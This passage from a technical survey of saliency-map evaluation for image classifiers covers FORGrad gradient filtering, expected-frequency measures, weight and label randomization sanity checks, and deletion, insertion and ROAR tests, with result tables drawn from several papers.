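Both findings are consistent with the gradient being right about the network it came from. A network with max-pooling does not respond to small changes at the three losing positions, and replacing the pooling layers produces a different network. Two networks with different gradients respond differently to small changes. Woerl and colleagues likewise say that saliency maps tend to capture information about the model, not about the phenomenon it models.

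Adversarial attacks give direct evidence that the grain can matter. Attackers often compute their changes to an image from the raw gradient, so the changes share its grain. These changes can alter the network's label while remaining invisible to people. Mehrpanah and colleagues cite an attack that changes a network's prediction by altering a single pixel. They argue that grain reflects sharp bends in the network's response. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a smooth response gives them similar slopes, while a response with sharp bends can give them very different ones.

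Their proof of this link replaces the network with a simpler mathematical model and assumes that the image has no sharp edges. Their experiments give the link some support. Networks trained with smoother activations had less grainy gradients and, when trained for longer, lower accuracy. This suggests that sharp responses help with classification, although ReLU networks also benefit from better-tested starting weights.

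For small enough changes to the input, then, the fine detail in the map does carry information about the individual network. It is a poor guide to what any well-trained network would use, and it may not predict the effect of larger changes, such as those that alter which pixel a pooling layer selects.

### FORGrad

Muzellec and colleagues consider most of this detail an artefact and remove it with a method called FORGrad, which applies a low-pass filter to the gradient before a saliency method uses it. For SmoothGrad, for example, the filter comes before the averaging.

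To choose the cutoff for each combination of network and saliency method, they try values from 224, which removes nothing, down to 0, and keep the one with the highest average "faithfulness" on 1,280 ImageNet images. This score is the insertion test result minus the deletion test result. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores pixels in order of the importance the map assigns them. A good map gives a high class probability during insertion and a low one during deletion.

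The table shows scores for ResNet50 before and after filtering. μFidelity measures how well a map's scores for random sets of pixels match the fall in output when those pixels are removed. Sensitivity measures how much a map changes when noise alters the image. The last two columns come from a separate run in which random noise replaced the removed pixels.

| Map | Faithfulness (higher is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Deletion with noise (lower is better) | Insertion with noise (higher is better) |
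|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.40 → 0.39 | 0.67 → 0.53 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.27 → 0.37 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.28 → 0.22 | 0.05 → 0.07 | 0.33 → 0.39 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.42 → 0.35 | 0.08 → 0.11 | 0.23 → 0.33 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
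| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.45 → 0.44 | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.31 → 0.34 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.46 → 0.44 | 0.003 → 0.004 | 0.12 → 0.13 | 0.28 → 0.33 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.45 → 0.46 | 0.003 → 0.005 | 0.12 → 0.13 | 0.29 → 0.33 |

Filtered SmoothGrad scores higher on faithfulness than Sobol (0.34) and comes close to RISE (0.41), two methods that explain a network by masking parts of the image many times. It takes 48 seconds for 100 images, while the masking methods take about ten minutes. The gains are smaller on a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling. There, the raw gradient's score rises only from 0.09 to 0.10.

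### Tuning an edit on its own test

The faithfulness gains are partly circular, because Muzellec and colleagues used the same score to choose the cutoff and to measure the gains. "No filtering" was one of the options, so on the tuning images the score could only rise or stay the same. They used different images for the final test, which protects against a cutoff that happened to suit the first set. But if blurred maps score higher for some reason unrelated to the model, they will do so on new images too.

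The other two measures in the table were not used to choose the cutoff. Sensitivity improves for four of the seven maps and worsens for three. μFidelity changes little and falls more often than it rises. Muzellec and colleagues nevertheless state in their conference slides that FORGrad improves the score on all other metrics.

The paper attributes the μFidelity result to a bias in the measure. Muzellec and colleagues made random maps with a single smooth blob, then scattered the blob's pixels across the image. The blobs scored 0.14 on μFidelity and the scattered versions 0.31, not far below the raw gradient's 0.39. So μFidelity gives scattered maps higher scores, and its flat scores are weak evidence against FORGrad. The faithfulness score did not favor smooth random maps, which is reassuring. But a blob in a random place often misses the object, so the check doesn't show what happens when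 we blur a map that already marks the right area.

The faithfulness score has two parts, insertion and deletion. In the run with random noise, filtering raised the insertion score for six of the seven maps but made the deletion score worse for five. Removing a filtered map's top-ranked pixels therefore usually hurts the network slightly less than removing the raw map's. The insertion scores may have risen because a smooth map restores whole patches, which a network can recognise more easily than scattered dots.

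The best cutoff frequency differs between saliency methods on the same network, and the best cutoff for faithfulness is not always the best for μFidelity. This is another reason to doubt that the detail above some frequency is simply an artefact of the network, because the same cutoff should then suit every method and every good test.

Muzellec and colleagues also offer evidence that doesn't depend on these scores. They altered images slightly and used the gradient to predict the network's new output. Filtered gradients predicted it almost as well as raw ones, and much better than a gradient of all zeros, so the researchers concluded that high frequencies are uninformative. But the result depends on how they altered the images, which they don't specify. If the alterations contained no fine detail, a filtered gradient would have to do as well as the raw one, even if the network responds strongly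 to texture.

The changes seem to have been broad. On the other two networks, the all-zero gradient had about ten times the error of the most heavily filtered one. If each pixel had been changed independently at random, a ratio this large would require about 99% of the gradient's squared length to lie in the coarsest waves. That seems unlikely, since the gradients are full of fine detail.

A fairer test would replace the deleted waves with random waves of the same strength. If the original waves predicted the network's behaviour better than the random ones, the filter would be removing information about that behaviour.

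### Expected frequency and the explanation gap

FORGrad's scores concern faithfulness to the model. Mehrpanah and colleagues instead ask how far an edit moves a map from the raw gradient, and they use spatial frequency to measure it. They first replace each pixel's score with its rank, then compute the strength of each wave, which is its squared amplitude. They average the strengths over all directions and scale them to add up to 1. Expected frequency is the average frequency weighted by strength:

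EF = Σ ω·S(ω)

where ω is a frequency and S(ω) its share of the total strength. If we skip the ranking step, the three parts of the row (5, 1, 3, −1) have strengths of 16, 4 and 16, so its expected frequency is (0·16 + 1·4 + 2·16)/36 = 1. For the filtered row (3, 3, 1, 1), it is 4/20 = 0.2.

Ranking the scores makes the measure independent of their scale, but it also magnifies small differences between nearby pixels. Even if most scores in a raw gradient are close to zero, their ranks can differ sharply from one pixel to the next.

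Their second quantity, the explanation gap, treats an edited map as the gradient of a surrogate f̃:

G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx, taken over the data

The gap is the squared L2 distance between the raw gradient and the edited map, summed over many images, so it measures fidelity to the gradient. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider it hard to measure because the surrogate is usually implicit, so they instead use the absolute change in expected frequency, |EF(raw gradient) − EF(edited map)|.

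The table gives expected frequencies averaged over 1,000 images, in the paper's units, with the estimated gap in brackets. The first two columns are for small convolutional networks trained on ImageNette, one with ReLUs and one with softplus. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer with GELU activations.

| Map | ReLU network | Softplus network | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) | 0.263 (0) | 0.222 (0) |
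| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.253 (0.010) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 (0.090) | 0.202 (0) | 0.294 (0.031) | 0.222 (0) |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 (0.005) | 0.204 (0.002) | 0.254 (0.009) | 0.224 (0.003) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.177 (0.025) | 0.133 (0.130) | 0.181 (0.041) |
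| LRP | 0.394 (0.005) | Undefined | 0.282 (0.019) | Undefined |

SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM all remove a lot of fine detail on the small ReLU network. SmoothGrad's estimated gap is a sixth as large on ResNet50 and nearly zero on the transformer.

### Does the change in frequency measure the gap?

The estimate can be zero for two very different maps. For example, (5, 1, 3, −1) and its mirror image (−1, 3, 1, 5) have the same expected frequency, so the estimated gap is 0, but their squared distance is 80. Likewise, shifting a heatmap sideways, from a dog to the sofa beside it, would leave its expected frequency nearly unchanged. This is a problem because a saliency map is meant to show where the important parts of an image are, although Mehrpanah and colleagues list insensitivity to shifts and rotations as an advantage.

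The same problem occurs with real methods. Integrated gradients has an estimated gap of only 0.007 on the small ReLU network, but Zhang and Farnia's direct L2 measurements show that its maps differ substantially from the raw gradient. SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation have similar estimated gaps on that network, even though SmoothGrad approximates the gradient of a blurred model and guided backpropagation loses most of the information about the class.

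We don't need to estimate the gap, because it depends only on the surrogate's gradient, which is by definition the edited map. Anyone who can compute the map's expected frequency can also subtract the raw gradient from the map. Maps on different scales need rescaling first, but comparing them by rank correlation would make this unnecessary.

The derivation also assumes that edits suppress high frequencies and leave low ones alone. But on ResNet50, guided backpropagation raises the expected frequency from 0.263 to 0.294, and LRP raises it too, so neither is a low-pass filter on this network. Because the estimate uses the absolute change, it doesn't distinguish added detail from removed detail.

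Guided backpropagation has zero gaps on the softplus network and the transformer because the software never edited those maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues used Captum, a software library for explaining networks, which applies the guided rule only to ReLU modules. If a network has none, Captum returns the ordinary gradient without an error. According to its documentation, it also misses ReLUs written as functions instead of modules. The zeros therefore don't show that guided backpropagation is faithful to the gradient of smoother networks.

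Another experiment in the same paper fits this explanation if we correct an apparent misprint. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained two versions of the transformer on ImageNette, one with ReLUs and one with GELU. The paper lists guided backpropagation's gap as 0 for the ReLU version and 0.014 for the GELU version, but these values seem to be swapped. In the paper's own figures, guided backpropagation changes the expected frequency from 0.239 to 0.253 for the ReLU version and only from 0.248 to 0.247 for the GELU version.

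## Randomization tests: does the map change when the model does?

An edge detector outlines the objects in a photograph without using a neural network, and its output can look much like a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps resemble such outlines most closely. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a map for the class "bird" may think the classifier relied on it, even though any other classifier, or an edge detector alone, would produce the same outline.

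Randomization tests check for this fault. The tester destroys what the network has learned, keeps the image and the saliency method the same, and measures how much the map changes.

### Scrambling the weights

The first test replaces trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Randomize the weights of the output layer and compute the map again.
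3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. Compare the map from each stage with the original.

A second version randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others trained, which helps show which layers a map depends on.

In the three-feature network, suppose we replace the output weights of f, (2, −3, 4), with (−3, 4, 2). The first layer is unchanged, so the same two ReLUs are on. The raw gradient goes from (2, −1, 3) to (−3, 1, −4). The rank correlation between the two maps is −1 if we keep the signs, but 1 if we take absolute values, which is the same value we would get if the weights had not changed.

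The guided map also changes, from (2, 2, 0) to (0, 4, −4). A guided map resembles its input only when a layer has many filters, and this network has just three hidden units. So we can't tell from the backward rule alone whether guided backpropagation will fail the test.

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 blocks. They also randomized the weights of a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). They drew the new weights from a normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

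They compared maps with four measures: rank correlation of signed values, rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM, and the correlation between histograms of gradients (HOG). A HOG records the directions of the edges in each small square of a picture, so this last measure compares the maps' outlines. As a reference for low scores, they compared the raw gradients of 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

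### Shuffling the labels

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the same architecture until it correctly predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These labels were unrelated to the images, so the network could only memorise them, and it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

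If the map of a CT scan stays the same for a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis. This test also avoids an oddity of the first one, because its weights come from training, though on a meaningless task. But it requires training a second network, and the paper's results cover only the small networks.

### Which maps changed

| Map | Weights scrambled from the output down | Labels shuffled |
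|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| SmoothGrad | Changes, but a noisy outline remains | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Does not change | Changes, but still marks most of the digit as positive |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Does not change | Not discussed separately |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Looks similar, but the signed rank correlation falls to zero | Signs change, but the digit stays visible |

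The description of SmoothGrad's noisy outline comes from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), which counts the result as a pass. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a guided map by the coarse Grad-CAM heatmap. It probably fails because the guided map supplies all the fine detail, and Grad-CAM only makes some regions brighter than others.

Adebayo and colleagues named only guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM as failures, but later papers sometimes report a much broader result. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) write in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* that the tests showed most gradient-based methods to be unaffected by randomization. Yet the raw gradient, the most basic of these methods, passed both tests.

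Completely randomizing a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays left its guided maps virtually unchanged. A doctor therefore could not use such a map to find out what the network had learned from the X-rays.

Even the raw gradient can show outlines that don't come from training. For example, suppose a one-layer network subtracts each pixel in a row from its right-hand neighbour, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. For the row (1, 1, 5, 5), only the ReLU at the jump in brightness is on, so the gradient is (0, −1, 1, 0) and marks the edge. Adebayo and colleagues explain that in networks of this kind, a pixel's gradient depends on which nearby units are on, and that pattern changes at edges. SmoothGrad's remaining outline may have the same cause.

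### Signs and shared zeros

The first published criticism was of an earlier version of the weight test. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that random networks produce maps similar to those of trained ones. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) replied that two choices in the analysis produced this similarity, at least for integrated gradients on MNIST.

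The first choice was to take absolute values. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the rank correlation between the trained and scrambled networks' maps fell to zero.

The second was to include pixels that score zero under any network. Integrated gradients multiplies each score by the difference between the pixel and a baseline, here a black image, so every black pixel scores zero. In a typical MNIST image, nearly 80% of the pixels are black. If a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other absolute scores are unrelated, the rank correlation is approximately

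3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

With p = 0.8 this is 0.98, so two unrelated maps look almost identical on this measure. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but still used absolute values, the correlation levelled off at about 0.4. They got nearly the same figure, 0.424, by multiplying the images by random vectors, which suggests all the remaining similarity came from the image.

The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports rank correlations both with and without signs, and its signed results agree with this criticism. But they also point out that many published heatmaps show absolute values, and in those the bird stays recognisable even after randomising the weights in several blocks of Inception v3. The values in an integrated gradients map therefore depend on the weights, but the usual way of displaying them can hide this. Sundararajan and Taly accept that visualisation needs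 more work, and suggest showing positive and negative scores separately.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues computed integrated gradients with and without multiplying by the input. On scrambled Inception networks, SSIM was about half as high without the multiplication, although the signed rank correlation was close to zero either way. For a text classifier, both versions changed completely. Such a network represents each word as a long list of numbers, and adding up the scores for that list lets positive and negative values cancel, so little of the input's structure remains. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication.

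### Another task, another result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can make a sound method fail a randomization test. An MNIST image contains one digit on a black background. If we measure importance by turning pixels black, only the digit's pixels can matter, whether the network is trained or random. The maps for both networks may then be right to mark the digit. Most ImageNet photographs pose a similar problem because they show one centred object, which is also what the label names.

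In causal terms, the task is a confounder. It determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses, so a result from one task doesn't separate the method's behaviour from the task's. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained network should use a different part of the image from a random one:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect whether the half was missing.
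- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to MNIST images. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, each with 99% accuracy.
- They put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one of them came from the five classes that determined the label. A fine-tuned ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy.

On all three tasks, guided maps of the trained network differed visibly from those of a random network. On the last two tasks, the trained network's maps also marked the right object. The raw gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer either method and may be too weak to tell methods apart.

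Their results disprove the claim that guided maps never depend on the weights. But they compared trained networks with fully random ones and judged the maps by eye. They did not randomize the top layers alone, so they didn't test the narrower finding that guided maps hardly depend on the layers that make the final decision. Training on the new tasks could also have changed the convolutional filters, which affect what parts of an image appear in a guided map.

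Passing the test on espresso and baboon pairs also doesn't make up for failing it on ordinary photographs, because an engineer debugging an ImageNet classifier needs a map that depends on that classifier's weights for those photographs. Cedro and Chlebus (2026) report in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* that pretraining increases how much maps depend on learned weights. A randomization result therefore applies to a particular combination of method, network and task.

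### What scrambling leaves in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from two tests that ranked guided backpropagation and the raw gradient in opposite orders. Guided backpropagation did worse when they scrambled the model's weights. But blurring the image regions it ranked highest reduced the class probability much more than blurring those the raw gradient ranked highest. They ran both tests on three ImageNet classifiers and 1,000 images.

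Part of their explanation is that scrambling from the top doesn't change everything a map should show. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no layer above can respond to it either. Suppose we add a fourth feature to the example network without connecting it to any of the ReLUs. Its true score is zero whatever the output weights are, so that part of a correct map must stay the same. They scrambled every layer above the twelfth in a trained VGG-16 and found that uniform areas such as grass and the surface of a lake stayed unimportant in LRP maps.

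Skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should therefore have stayed similar, and the LRP map did. This is a good objection to randomizing one layer at a time, but it applies less to the cascading test, which starts with the output layer, because no skip connection goes around that layer.

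Their third argument is that regions with strong activations tend to stay prominent after scrambling. The layers below the scrambled part still produce the same activations, and a large activation usually contributes more than a small one even when the weights above are random. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as large. If the larger activations' total contribution to a unit is positive, the smaller activations' total has only about a 3% chance of matching or exceeding it. With a hundred times as many small activations as large ones, the chance rises to 25%.

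This argument applies better to some methods than to others. Binder and colleagues prove the step from contributions to map scores for gradient times input, Shapley values and one version of LRP. For these methods, a contribution is a weight multiplied by an activation. The raw gradient uses the weight without the activation, and the proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation. The argument also doesn't explain why a signed map for one class should stay similar when the output weights are random, since evidence for the class is then as likely to count against it as for it. Binder and colleagues say the mismatch is worst for absolute values.

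The two test results for guided backpropagation are compatible. A map can outline the main object in a photograph without depending on the output weights, and blurring that object usually lowers the probability of the correct class.

### Random noise passes

A saliency method that ignored the network and drew fresh random noise each time would pass the weight test almost perfectly. When Adebayo and colleagues compared two random maps, the SSIM was below 0.001. SSIM contains the covariance between the two maps, and Binder and colleagues prove that if this can't be negative on average, maps with zero covariance, such as independent random noise, get the lowest expected score.

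Grain in a raw gradient therefore makes the randomization test easier to pass, and removing it can make an edited map look less sensitive to the weights. Suppose the raw gradients of a trained and a scrambled network share 10% of their variance, because the lower layers are the same, and the other 90% is unrelated grain. Their correlation is then 0.10. If smoothing removes nine tenths of the grain's variance and leaves the shared part unchanged, the correlation rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09) = 0.53, even though the networks themselves haven't changed.

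Blank areas also inflate SSIM for sparse maps. If two unrelated maps each keep a random 2% of their pixels, more than a third of all 5-by-5 windows, the size Adebayo and colleagues used, are blank in both maps and get a perfect score of 1. In real sparse maps the marked pixels tend to cluster, which leaves even more windows blank.

For these reasons, directly comparing the similarity scores of a raw gradient and an edited map is risky. A fairer baseline for each edit would be the similarity between unrelated maps after the same edit. Binder and colleagues would use the score only to test whether scrambling has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

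Setting scores to zero can also turn a poor result into a pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) computes maps for all the classes and sets a pixel's score to zero where the chosen class loses to the others. With this change, gradient times input and LRP pass the tests. The edit sensibly adds information about the other classes. But scrambling the weights also scrambles which class wins at each pixel, so the pattern of zeros would change even if the remaining scores were still mostly a copy of the image. The paper calls for tests that disrupt the network less.

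### Two revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two fixes for the weight test, also called the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT randomizes the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of using a similarity measure. The idea is that the map should lose its structure when a trained network is randomized. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that both variants make the test more reliable.

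Efficient MPRT solves the problem of random noise, because a map that is noise from the start can't become much more complex. It also needs only one randomized network instead of one for every layer. But it doesn't show which layers matter, and it can miss a real change, because a map doesn't become more complex when its marks move to another part of the image.

Sparse maps are a particular problem for this test. Suppose an edit always marks exactly k pixels and gives each a score of 1. The map's Gini index and entropy, both common measures of complexity, then depend only on k and the size of the image. Neither can rise after randomization, so the map would fail even if it marked entirely different pixels.

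### Three measures, three answers

Results in *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) show how much the similarity measure matters. The paper rewrites a trained ReLU network as the difference between two networks with no negative weights. SplitLRP applies layer-wise relevance propagation to this pair, and SplitGrad uses the pair's gradients. Zimmermann and Loho randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps from before and after. A lower similarity score means that the map changed more, and a range of scores covers several versions of a method.

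| Map | HOG | Rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| Gradient times input | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| DeconvNet | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| SplitLRP | 0.994–0.998 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.446–0.562 |
| SplitGrad | 0.677–0.795 | 0.149–0.711 | 0.091–0.306 |

SplitLRP maps hardly changed on rank correlation and HOG. On SSIM they seem to have changed substantially, even more than gradient times input, whose rank correlation was close to zero. The most sensitive map also differed by measure. It was the raw gradient on HOG, gradient times input on rank correlation, and SplitGrad on SSIM.

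The SSIM scores for SplitLRP may reflect only a change in the map's strength. Multiplying a whole map by a constant s leaves rank correlation and the HOG correlation essentially unchanged, but lowers SSIM to about (2s/(1 + s²))². A map that kept the same pattern but became 2.2 to 2.6 times as strong would score between 0.45 and 0.56, which is almost the range in the table. Such a change is plausible because the scores in an LRP map add up to the network's output, and random weights change that output. If the maps were not rescaled before the comparison, SSIM may have measured a difference that disappears when they are displayed as heatmaps.

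Zimmermann and Loho also conclude that SplitLRP is fairly insensitive to these layers and attribute this to the non-negative weights. Their explanation fits the proof by Sixt and colleagues that a long product of non-negative matrices loses the original signal.

The raw gradient's rank correlation of 0.416 looks high compared with the near-zero values in the original tests. Zimmermann and Loho label this column as signed, but they computed the map with Captum's default settings, which return absolute values. Using absolute values probably accounts for much of the difference.

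### Does the calculation change even if the map doesn't?

A saliency map adds up the effects of a huge number of paths through the network, so very different sets of paths can produce similar maps. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) measures the change in the paths themselves. It treats the backward pass as a probability distribution over paths from the output to the input, and compares two networks by the Hellinger distance between their distributions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no path in common.

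The distance rose sharply as soon as the first layer was randomized, then stayed close to the value for fully random networks. Some of the maps changed much less. For one version of LRP on a vision transformer, the map still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original after complete randomization. Across individual images, the change in the routes was almost unrelated to the change in the map.

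So a method can fail the test even though every step of its calculation uses the network's weights. This helps locate the fault in the final sum, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't make the map reliable. An engineer who sees only the heatmap can't recover the information lost in that sum.

### What a pass is worth

A map that stays the same when a tester changes some of a model's weights can't explain what those weights do. It may still depend on the unchanged weights, such as those in the lower layers when only the top layers are scrambled. Adebayo and colleagues add that it may also show something useful about the architecture.

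Passing the test supports a much weaker conclusion. Suppose we turn every raw gradient map upside down. This moves the pixels of every map in the same way, so the rank correlation between the trained and scrambled networks' maps stays the same. The upside-down map therefore passes whenever the raw gradient does, even though it marks the wrong pixels in almost every photograph.

Thresholding, smoothing and filtering can also pass a randomization test because they start from gradients that change with the weights. If a SmoothGrad map changes when the model is trained on shuffled labels, this shows that averaging did not erase the gradient's dependence on training, but not whether 15% noise was a better choice than 5%, or whether the pixels ranked highest after averaging matter to the network. Sparse MoreauGrad reverses the sign of every score, which a randomization test could not detect because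 the signs are reversed in both of the maps it compares.

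## Deletion, insertion and retraining tests

Other tests remove or restore the pixels a map marks to check directly whether the network depends on them. The results depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels and on whether the network is retrained on the altered images.

### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (2018) scores the deletion and insertion tests by the area under the class-probability curve. A good map has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

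If we measure area as the average height of the curve, the deletion area equals the intact output minus the AOPC, so the two scores rank maps identically if they use the same steps. In practice the steps differ, because Samek and colleagues removed only about 16% of each image, while the RISE test removes all of it.

Curves with different shapes can also have the same area. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) gives the example of an albatross photograph with a deletion area of 0.27, and interprets this to mean that the network stops recognizing the albatross once about 27% of the pixels are gone. That is right if the probability stays at 1 until that point and then collapses, but a steady decline from 1 that reaches zero at 54% gives the same area.

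In the three-feature network at x = (1, 1, 0), setting x1 to zero lowers f by 2, and setting x2 to zero raises it by 1. Deleting x3 changes nothing because it is already zero. Deletion therefore ranks x3 last by size of effect, but x3 has the largest slope, and raising it by only 0.1 raises f by 0.3. Both results are correct because the gradient measures the effect of a very small change, while deletion usually measures the effect of a large one.

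Deletion and insertion can also disagree with each other. Suppose a model computes max(x1, x2) + 0.5·x3 and all three features equal 1. Map A ranks them x1, x3, x2, and map B ranks them x3, x1, x2. If absent features are set to zero, the output averages 1 for map A and 0.875 for map B in both tests. A lower average is better for deletion and a higher one is better for insertion, so B scores better on deletion and A on insertion. This happens because x1 and x2 are redundant. Inserting x1 alone produces most of the output, but deleting it changes nothing while x2 is still present.

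Shanklin and colleagues argue that such tests check different claims. Deletion checks whether the output depends on the marked features, and insertion checks whether those features are enough to support it. They recommend choosing the test that fits the map's intended use. Deletion is the better choice for an engineer who wants to know whether the person beside the gas pump caused the label "tricycle", because that is a question about dependence.

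### What replaces a deleted pixel

A network needs a value for every pixel, so no test can leave one out. According to *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023), the RISE deletion test ends with a black image and the insertion test starts from a blurred one. Other versions of the insertion test blur the image segment by segment.

The choice of replacement value can reverse a result. If we replace deleted features in the example with 1 instead of 0, deleting x1 or x2 changes nothing and deleting x3 raises f from 1 to 4, so only x3 matters. The raw gradient ranks x3 first but gets an AOPC of −2.25, the worst of any order, because only a fall in the output counts as a success.

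The purpose of an explanation sometimes determines which replacement values to use. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for explaining refused loans. It replaces the applicant's values with those of an approved reference profile, which suits the question of why the bank refused this applicant but would have approved another. There is no such obvious reference for a photograph of a bird.

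Sarpong and Commey distinguish replacing a feature without regard to the others from replacing it with a value that is plausible given the others. The two approaches agree only when features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are far from being. A black square over the middle of a bird is unlike anything in the training set, so the network's reaction may have little to do with losing the part of the bird it covers. Wang and colleagues note that the effect of losing important features is hard to separate from the damage caused by the removal itself.

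*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) shows how large this damage can be. The study ran the deletion test on a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and removed patches in four ways. Two set patches to values ten standard deviations below ("black") or above ("white") the mean, outside the range of the real scans. The third used the darkest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, leaves pixel values unchanged and excludes the patch from the transformer's computation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

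| Map | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Under black masking, every method scored close to random, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored slightly worse. With three classes, an area of 0.355 is close to the one-in-three confidence of a guess, so almost any black patch probably ruined the prediction immediately. Under attention masking, the best maps scored clearly better than a random order.

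The top-scoring method also changed with the replacement, from Gradient Attention Rollout to Grad-CAM, but this is weaker evidence because the two methods' confidence intervals overlap. Poolpol and colleagues tested only maps built from attention weights or from activations inside the network, so their results are a reason for caution about the deletion test but don't show whether smoothing or thresholding a gradient helps.

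### Retraining after removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A trained classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information the classifier needed was still in the images, so most of the original drop in accuracy came from their unfamiliar appearance.

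Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this result:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image with the original network.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from random starting weights on the altered training images, five for each map and level of removal.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

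Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR with a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They compared each map's pixel ranking with a random ranking and with one from a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. SmoothGrad and its variants averaged gradients over 15 noisy copies of each image, and the squared version squares each gradient before averaging. They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

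| Map | Food-101, top 90% removed | Food-101, only top 10% kept | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 68.4 | 68.1 | 38.1 | 37.2 |
| Sobel filter | 69.6 | 69.1 | 44.3 | 44.8 |
| Raw gradient | 78.4 | 78.8 | 56.1 | 57.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.7 | 77.3 | 59.8 | 62.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1 | 83.3 | 65.0 | 64.6 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 8.3 | 73.1 | 12.4 | 55.3 |
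| VarGrad | 15.7 | 74.2 | 9.2 | 55.0 |

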